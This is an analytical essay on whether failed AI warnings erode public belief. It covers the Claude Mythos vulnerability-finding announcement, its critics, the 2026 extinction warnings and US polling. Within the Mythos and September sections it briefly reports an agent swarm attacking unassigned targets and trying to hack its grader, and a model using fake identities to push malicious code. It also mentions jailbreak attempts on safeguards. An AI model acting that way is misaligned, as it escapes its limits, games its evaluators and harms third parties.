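| Warning | Stated probability | Stated date | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use GPT-2 for spam, abuse and fake news | None | None | False alarm, though partly right about later models |
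| AI fakes will swing the 2024 elections | Rarely any | 2024 | False alarm |
| Chatbots will change voters' minds in large numbers | None | None | Undecided |
| AI will supply the missing knowledge for biological weapons | "Substantial risk" | 2025 to 2026 | Undecided, possibly an averted harm |
| AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks | Stated as fact | 2023 to 2024 | Exaggeration |
| AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe | Varies widely | Usually none | Undecided |

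None of the six warnings is known to be a fabrication. The ransomware paper shares some features with the stories of 1917, two warnings were honest errors, and three are unresolved. Six prominent cases are not a representative sample of AI warnings, and a vendor's invented statistic could easily have escaped notice. But critics have had years to find an AI equivalent of the corpse factory story, and the ransomware paper, a bad working paper, is the best candidate so far.

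The third premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Some AI warnings have failed, which gives listeners a reason to think some of the speakers careless. By the earlier arithmetic, this should lower belief in those speakers' next warnings without destroying it. Different warnings also mostly came from different people. Someone who was misled by the ransomware paper has learned something about its authors and about security companies' statistics, but almost nothing about virology. Amodei is the main exception, since he helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later gave the warning about biological weapons. A listener could reasonably hold the announcement against him when judging the later warning, but only slightly, because the announcement said that it might be a mistake.

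## Past errors or present motives: why critics doubted the warnings of 2026

Critics who doubted AI companies' warnings in 2026 argued that earlier warnings had come to nothing, that the companies profit when people think their models are powerful, or often both. Someone who doubts a warning because earlier ones failed should doubt anyone who repeats it, including a professor who owns no shares in the companies, but someone who doubts it only because the companies profit should still listen to the professor.

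The argument from atrocity propaganda holds only if critics doubted the warnings of 2026 because earlier warnings had proved false. If they doubted them because of AI companies' profit motive, they would have distrusted the companies even if every earlier warning had come true.

### What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Without giving a probability or a precise date, the company warned of misuse: it expected this ability to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and said the consequences "could be severe".

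*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They gave it a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked it to find a security flaw, and left it to work. Many copies ran at once, each starting on a different file, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000.

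A flaw is dangerous only if somebody can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

Outsiders could check little of this, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document changes. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed in April, but until then the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real.

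Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they could pay for the model. The precaution therefore also introduced an expensive product to some of the world's largest customers.

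### The objections in April

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, complained that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated tools or said how often its reports were wrong. She also pointed out that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the claims. These objections are about evidence, and would apply equally to a charity giving its first warning. But Khlaaf also questioned Anthropic's motive, calling the announcement "a marketing post".

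Gary Marcus thought the danger was overstated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by turning off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in does limited damage. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than earlier models.

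He was right that the sandbox was off in the Firefox test, though Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit that escaped two layers of sandboxing. His point about open-weight models is weaker. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort in which all eight models tested found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. But a reader replied on Newport's blog that Fort's company had given its models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Searching a whole program is much harder, and Fort's company said its own results were an upper limit on what those models could do alone.

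Whether Mythos was a small improvement over Opus 4.6 depends on the measure. Newport considers the rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent on a standard cybersecurity test solid but incremental. But Mythos also failed about half as many of the test's tasks, and the gap between the models on Firefox exploits was very large.

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, concludes that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. This advice follows from the companies' profit motive, even without any past errors. If a company would announce danger whether or not it was real, its announcement is no more informative than the liar's warning in the earlier worked example. An outside test can still change the mind of a listener who doesn't trust the company.

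Other critics did bring up the past. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In June, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other Anthropic leaders had also signed the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of using the same "Scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years.

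Marcus treats the old false alarm as evidence of a motive, reasoning that people who got publicity from a frightening announcement in 2019 would try it again. A failed warning can thus make listeners suspect self-interest even if it was an honest mistake, which makes past errors and present motives hard to separate. But this suspicion is directed at particular people. Marcus does not think that AI is safe, and in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he praised Anthropic's restraint and argued that governments should decide what companies may release, because nobody can tell real concern from marketing.

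### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

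These networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the result was like scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, though he still thought Mythos was "a big deal". ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also reports that this version completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

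Anthropic took longer to answer Khlaaf's question about false positives. In April it reported only that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. The May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an error rate. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read) that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6 percent of them genuine, so about one report in eleven was wrong. But they agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 62.4 percent of cases.

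Anthropic also said in May that developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, partly because the volunteers who maintain much of this software could not keep up. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs "fishy" and objected that Anthropic still expected people to take its word for the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The institute's simulated attacks don't settle whether he was right, because they measured whether a model could carry out a whole break-in.

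By September more of the data was public, and it was less favorable to Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger where Anthropic lists the findings it has reported. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as fixed, about twice as many as the ledger.

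Garrity thinks the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's figure for genuine flaws, by then 91.4 percent. They might, but a company can withdraw a report in a day while a repair takes weeks, so withdrawals will be overrepresented among closed cases. A real flaw can also fall outside what the maintainers consider their responsibility. The severity ratings are better evidence of exaggeration, even if maintainers overrate their own code. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's own ledger, and he still calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

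### The public release and misuse since

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). Marcus took the release as proof that the April alarm had been theatre, since a model too dangerous to release in April was on sale two months later.

But the public did not get the ability that Anthropic had warned about, as the title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates. Anthropic explained that separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, which a weaker model then answers instead. Only approved organizations got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models eventually, once it had better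 safeguards, so the June release was not a reversal. It is less clear whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for any request, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. The people behind them used its weaker models. The one case involving a Mythos-class model was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers. The report covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic caught, so it is not evidence about any it missed, and it covers nothing after August. In November, a Fortune headline quoted an expert's warning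 of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days. It is unclear whether people misusing a Mythos-class model had any part in that.

The April warning was right about what Mythos could do. Independent testers confirmed that it could break into weakly defended networks, and reviewers confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws within seven weeks. Anthropic exaggerated how serious many of the other flaws were. The evidence it had published by August did not show the predicted wave of attacks, but the company may have averted them by keeping the dangerous ability from the public and helping others repair their software. Only the release of an equally capable model without safeguards would show what criminals would have done with Mythos.

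Mythos is therefore a poor example of crying wolf, and the comparison with GPT-2 fails. OpenAI listed harms people might do with GPT-2 and later saw little sign of them. Anthropic's claim in April was about what Mythos could do, and outsiders could begin testing it that same month.

### The warnings of September

Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He was warning about loss of control of AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the journalist Yashar Ali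 (2026).

A few days later, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

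Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators straight away. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation.

Amodei's forecast is easier to check than most such warnings because its time range ends in September 2027. Still, he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, so the absence of an attack by then would not refute him. Researchers would have to test what the agents of 2027 can do, as the AI Security Institute tested Mythos.

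### A sales pitch or a bid to shape the rules

In October the media scholar Michael Serazio argued that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. In his view, companies that hope to be worth trillions need customers to think the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and saying it could kill everyone makes it sound that way. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) begins by recalling that prominent people called for a pause in much the same words in March 2023. Serazio doesn't say they were wrong. He grants that the risks can be real, but says the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speakers intend it.

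If that is his whole claim, it gives readers no reason to believe the warnings less, because a true statement can also be good advertising. The motive matters only if it would lead people to give the warning without grounds, and "intentional or not" leaves open whether it would.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product look powerful. He mentions the coming stock market listings, but he also cites failed predictions. Some were warnings, such as those of mass unemployment. Many of the others were promises, including Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars in ten. These promises are evidence that technology executives forecast badly, but they don't show a tendency to exaggerate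 danger and, if anything, suggest that executives are too optimistic.

Jones also says that the public increasingly doesn't know what to believe, though he cites no poll or study. He accepts much of what the warnings claim, writing that rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure is a serious risk, but he distrusts the people giving the warnings and objects to their round numbers.

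Other critics suspect that the companies want to write their own rules. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the companies were courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation before the midterm elections and their stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be an expensive way to seek publicity.

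Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the regulatory charge without accusing Amodei of lying. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but gives way to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also says that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. His best example is the embedded evaluators. He argues that if Anthropic's backers pay them well, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check, and if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will soon apply for jobs there. He thinks bank supervision works only because the government requires it.

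This is a good reason to want a different law, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. A reader could accept everything Amodei says about swarms of agents and still want Congress, instead of Anthropic, to choose the evaluators. Unlike Karpf, critics who conclude that there is no danger because Amodei would profit from this remedy skip a step in their reasoning.

Coxon's case is the best test of the two explanations, because he had left the company and had probably given up millions of dollars in shares. If profit were the only reason for doubt, critics should have doubted him much less than they doubted Amodei. Serazio still counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch. Jones dismisses it too, mostly because Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone. Khlaaf made a similar point in September. According to the AI Now Institute, she told CNN that scientific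 claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

Critics therefore also doubted people who did not stand to profit, which counts against the simplest version of the profit explanation. But this doesn't show that past errors caused the doubt. Critics who want evidence would have asked Coxon for it even if nobody had warned about AI before, and an employee who left last week may still look like part of the industry. Their response to a professor with no ties to any company would be a better test, but these critics wrote mainly about people in the industry. The critics are also professional commentators, so their views are a poor guide to what the public thought.

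### Scott Alexander's three replies

In October, Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about outside experts includes a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began campaigning the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise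 not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the fear exists only because companies profit from it. Hubinger is an interested party, but his 10 percent is close to the figure many academics give, though he applied it to a single decade. Alexander overreaches when he writes that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, because a survey and a list of names can't establish that. He also mentions only in passing that the third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, is not worried. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a commercial interest in AI evidently doesn't make everybody talk about extinction. Agreement among independent experts shows only that profit didn't produce their belief, and they could all still be wrong.

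Alexander's history of Amodei is equally hard for the cynics to explain. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about the risk that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast he worried that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped to get them to cooperate. He was asking for something similar in 2026, so he is very unlikely to have invented the idea to sell shares.

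But Amodei has expected disaster since 2013, so he might warn of it whatever he saw in his own laboratory. That would make him a biased source even if he is honest. Alexander himself describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. This description suggests that Amodei was sincere, but it also casts doubt on his judgment and gives some support to critics who bring up GPT-2. In Amodei's favour, his advice has changed with the technology. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. A person who sounds the same alarm every year would have supported the pause. Amodei's history also isn't evidence that executives who came to the subject later are sincere, and Karpf,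 who believes Amodei, says he can't believe Sam Altman or Elon Musk in the same way.

The claim that the plot would be dumb holds better for some warnings than for others. Telling the world that your product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, bans and frightened customers, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. A company could find a safer sales pitch. But the Mythos warning advertised an ability to find thousands of flaws, which a bank or a software company would pay for. Marcus says that Anthropic's valuation jumped afterwards. Martin told Scientific American that organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity", and he and Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, extended the point to security vendors and corporate security chiefs, who also gain when people are afraid. A warning can therefore be profitable without any plot, and the people who give it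 may not notice how much they benefit.

### The comparison with 1917 and 1925

The corpse factory story damaged the British government's credibility because people came to believe the state had deceived them to keep a war going. Critics could point to the mistranslation, an official pamphlet and Lloyd George's remark that the government had known better.

The critics of 2026 have much less evidence than this. They argue from incentives, missing data and inflated severity ratings, and none of the critics discussed here produces a memo or confession showing that a company knew its warning was false. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* comes closest to alleging fraud. It points out that the model's 244-page technical report never gives the number of flaws found and uses the word "thousands" only about something else. But Carlini and colleagues gave the number in a companion article published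 the same day, and by the next month outside reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 flaws.

Insiders' statements also suggest that the AI warnings were sincere. In 1917 the heads of British propaganda apparently doubted the corpse factory story while their offices let it spread. At Anthropic, by contrast, a researcher resigned because he thought the company was taking the danger too lightly, and a senior colleague who stayed publicly agreed with him. If these people are overstating the danger, they seem to believe what they are saying. Their warnings would then be exaggerations or false alarms rather than fabrications and, by the earlier calculation, should damage their credibility less.

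One false story about Mythos did spread much as the corpse factory story had in 1917. Both began with an accurate statement about an ordinary procedure, which people turned into something horrifying. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces a viral claim that the model had broken into the US National Security Agency. A senator had described an exercise in which the agency used Mythos to probe its own networks, and people misread his words as news of a real attack.

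The Mythos announcement deserved belief because outsiders tested the product, and Anthropic's willingness to speak against its own product added little. A warning of that kind might seem more believable than a charge against an enemy, such as the British claim that Germans boiled corpses, which the British had every reason to make and nothing to lose by making. People usually believe a carmaker that announces its brakes are faulty, because the admission is expensive. But the Mythos announcement was more like a locksmith announcing that his new pick opens every door in town, which is a boast as well as a warning.

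Admissions that a model misbehaves are closer to the carmaker's, since customers want a capable model but not one that disobeys them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that during an AI Security Institute test the model invented fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Anthropic called this behaviour severe, which seems unlikely to help it sell Mythos 5. Amodei's call to slow down is only partly an admission of this kind. He admitted that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, but his main example was a failure at OpenAI, his company's chief rival, and that example deserves some of the caution due to any charge against a competitor.

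## What polls and government decisions show about belief in AI warnings

If failed warnings had made people discount new ones, opinion polls should show fewer people worrying about AI than a few years ago and more people calling the warnings hype, and officials who decline to act should be citing warnings that failed. Each of these signs could have another cause. People also worry less about a technology once they have used it for a while, and an official can cite an old mistake as an excuse. But if all three signs are missing, either the effect is small or something is offsetting it.

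### What Americans said in September 2026

From 13 to 15 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate, about two thirds in total. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

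In the same poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look powerful or important. The 26 percent figure is the closest measure in these polls of how many people think the warnings are hype. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether that share is growing.

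Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm autonomously. The clearest false alarms so far, about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections, were both warnings of misuse. If false alarms strongly reduced belief in the kind of danger they were about, people should have become less concerned about misuse relative to autonomous harm. But people might fear misuse more regardless of whether earlier warnings were right, because they can picture a criminal with a chatbot more easily than a rogue machine.

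The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said "too slowly". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

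The percentages depend heavily on the question. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The results probably differ because "destroy" covers disasters that leave some people alive, and because registered voters differ from adults in general. Belief is unlikely to have halved in eight months while other measures of worry were rising. Similarly, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) in May that AI was moving too fast, seven points more than in the AP-NORC poll. The two pollsters use different panels, so the gap is not evidence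 that people became less worried over the summer.

### The dip of 2024

Polls can show a trend only when pollsters repeat a question in the same words. In the longest series, pollsters ask people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might bring about the end of humanity. YouGov (2023) asked Americans this in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey from the end of 2024 that used almost the same words, and YouGov (2025) repeated the question in summer 2025.

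| Date | Adults questioned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be due to chance, and it is what we would expect if people were discounting warnings about AI. The 2024 elections had just passed without the predicted flood of AI fakes. In December 2024 the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount predictions of catastrophe, and these figures give his claim some support.

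But concern had recovered by June 2025, when it stood at 43 percent, up from 37 percent in March. That is about the largest rise that chance alone would be likely to produce. If failed warnings caused the dip, their effect lasted less than two years, and the recovery began well before the Mythos announcement and the rogue agents of 2026.

Failed warnings may not have caused the dip. YouGov first asked its question within two weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when the idea of extinction was widely covered in the news, so the series probably starts near a peak of attention. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also shows a dip in answers to a question that doesn't mention catastrophe. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. A failed forecast of extinction gives people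 little reason to think that AI is doing less harm today. A simpler explanation is that people warmed to AI in general while chatbots were new and useful, and then cooled.

In the survey at the end of 2024, when concern was at its lowest, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. The argument from atrocity propaganda predicts the opposite, because people who follow AI closely have heard the most failed warnings and so should discount new ones the most. The survey is only weak evidence against the argument, because respondents rated their own knowledge and people may read about AI because it worries them.

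Other measures have risen or held steady since then. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 it was 55 percent, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the increase as Americans turning against AI. The figure was 53 percent in September, so the Mythos announcement and the September warnings, both made between the two polls, hardly affected it. Some respondents may have discounted them, while others may have believed them and still expected a chatbot to be useful in daily life, which is what the question is about. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that concern was growing in the week of the September warnings.

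### Party and belief

Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same false alarms, but only liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Past false alarms can't explain this difference unless conservatives noticed them more or minded them more.

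A change of government explains it better. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, under President Biden, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under President Trump, the figures had nearly reversed, to 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed. This is close to what Orwell described in 1943, when he wrote that people decide what to believe according to which side it helps.

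Many voters in both parties worry about AI. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of Trump's voters and 70 percent of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and equal shares of both called it almost certain. The Rutgers survey found that majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation. The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

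Conservatives may still be discounting warnings. The alarming news of 2026 might have made them as worried as liberals if they had not remembered earlier warnings that came to nothing. The polls can't rule out discounting among conservatives or anyone else. If the year's incidents raised public concern by fifteen points and old false alarms lowered it by five, pollsters would record only a gain of ten. The argument's second premise, that failed warnings lower belief, would then be true, but its fourth, that nothing offsets the effect, would be false.

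### Distrusting the companies and fearing the product

Most Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies, who give many of the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29 percent had "not so much" trust in them and 45 percent had none, a total of 74 percent. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent both distrusted the leaders and had this concern.

This combination is consistent because trust in a company's leader covers more than whether the leader tells the truth. A person may accept that Amodei is sincerely afraid of his own product and still not want him in charge of it. The Politico poll fits this explanation, since about half of the public thought the leaders believed their warnings, roughly twice the share who told Quinnipiac they had at least some trust in them.

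Distrust can even increase fear. People who think the owners of a nearby chemical plant are reckless will not feel safer when the owners say there might be a leak. In May, CBS News (2026) asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and 78 percent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, while the same proportion said they wanted to replace human workers. Many of these people also thought the companies meant to do good, since 71 percent said they wanted to advance science and medicine. Still, someone who thinks a company wants power has reason to expect it to risk other people's safety.

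In 1943, Roger Allen and Victor Cavendish-Bentinck doubted reports of gas chambers partly because they distrusted the Polish and Jewish witnesses, who were accusing others. The distrusted speakers of 2026 are warning about a technology they are building themselves. Distrust of them therefore gives listeners a reason to doubt the warnings, but also a reason to fear what they will build, and the polls suggest that for many people the fear is stronger. Listeners also have other grounds for an opinion, such as academics' warnings or their own experience with chatbots.

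Distrust does more damage when a company warns of something specific. If a laboratory says that a model needs two more months of testing, or that Congress should pass one bill and not another, general fear of AI doesn't help the public judge whether the laboratory is right. People would need someone else to judge for them, and few institutions seem able to do it. In the CBS poll of 2,064 adults, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

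### Worry without priority

Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the same poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters thought this but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. The poll preceded the September warnings, and the figure may have risen since.

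Jain calls this not caring, but voters may have had other reasons. Nearly as many people prefer the Republicans on AI (21 percent) as the Democrats (23 percent), so a worried voter can't do much about AI by voting, whereas the parties offer a clear choice on taxes or abortion. People also tend to rank problems they feel now, like prices, above one that may come in ten years. Whatever the reason, these voters had not dismissed the warning. Like the Americans of 1938 who condemned the persecution of Jews but opposed admitting refugees, they believed it but did not act on it.

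People who say AI may destroy humanity have a reason to keep using it, much as people who think climate change is a disaster still drive to work. One person's boycott would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and that person would lose a tool that is useful every day. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles therefore puts too much weight on the fact that people with these fears still use AI.

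Americans do say they want the government to act. Eighty-six percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. People give up nothing by answering a poll this way, and support might shrink if a pause made a popular product worse or more expensive. But if most people thought the warnings were empty, 86 percent would have little reason to accept slower development as a precaution.

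### Governments that acted

In June 2026 the Trump administration interfered with American companies' AI releases, which it would have had no reason to do if it considered AI warnings hype. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these measures as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

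The officials responsible evidently believed that the models were powerful. It is less clear that they believed the warnings, because export controls are used to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The officials may have been thinking of China's hackers, American hospitals, or both. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

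The cryptography case is a clearer sign of belief. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their cryptography research had uncovered. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. If the report is accurate, the agency wanted more caution than the companies that had raised the alarm. It employs many of the country's cryptographers, so it could judge the weaknesses for itself without relying on Anthropic's record of past warnings.

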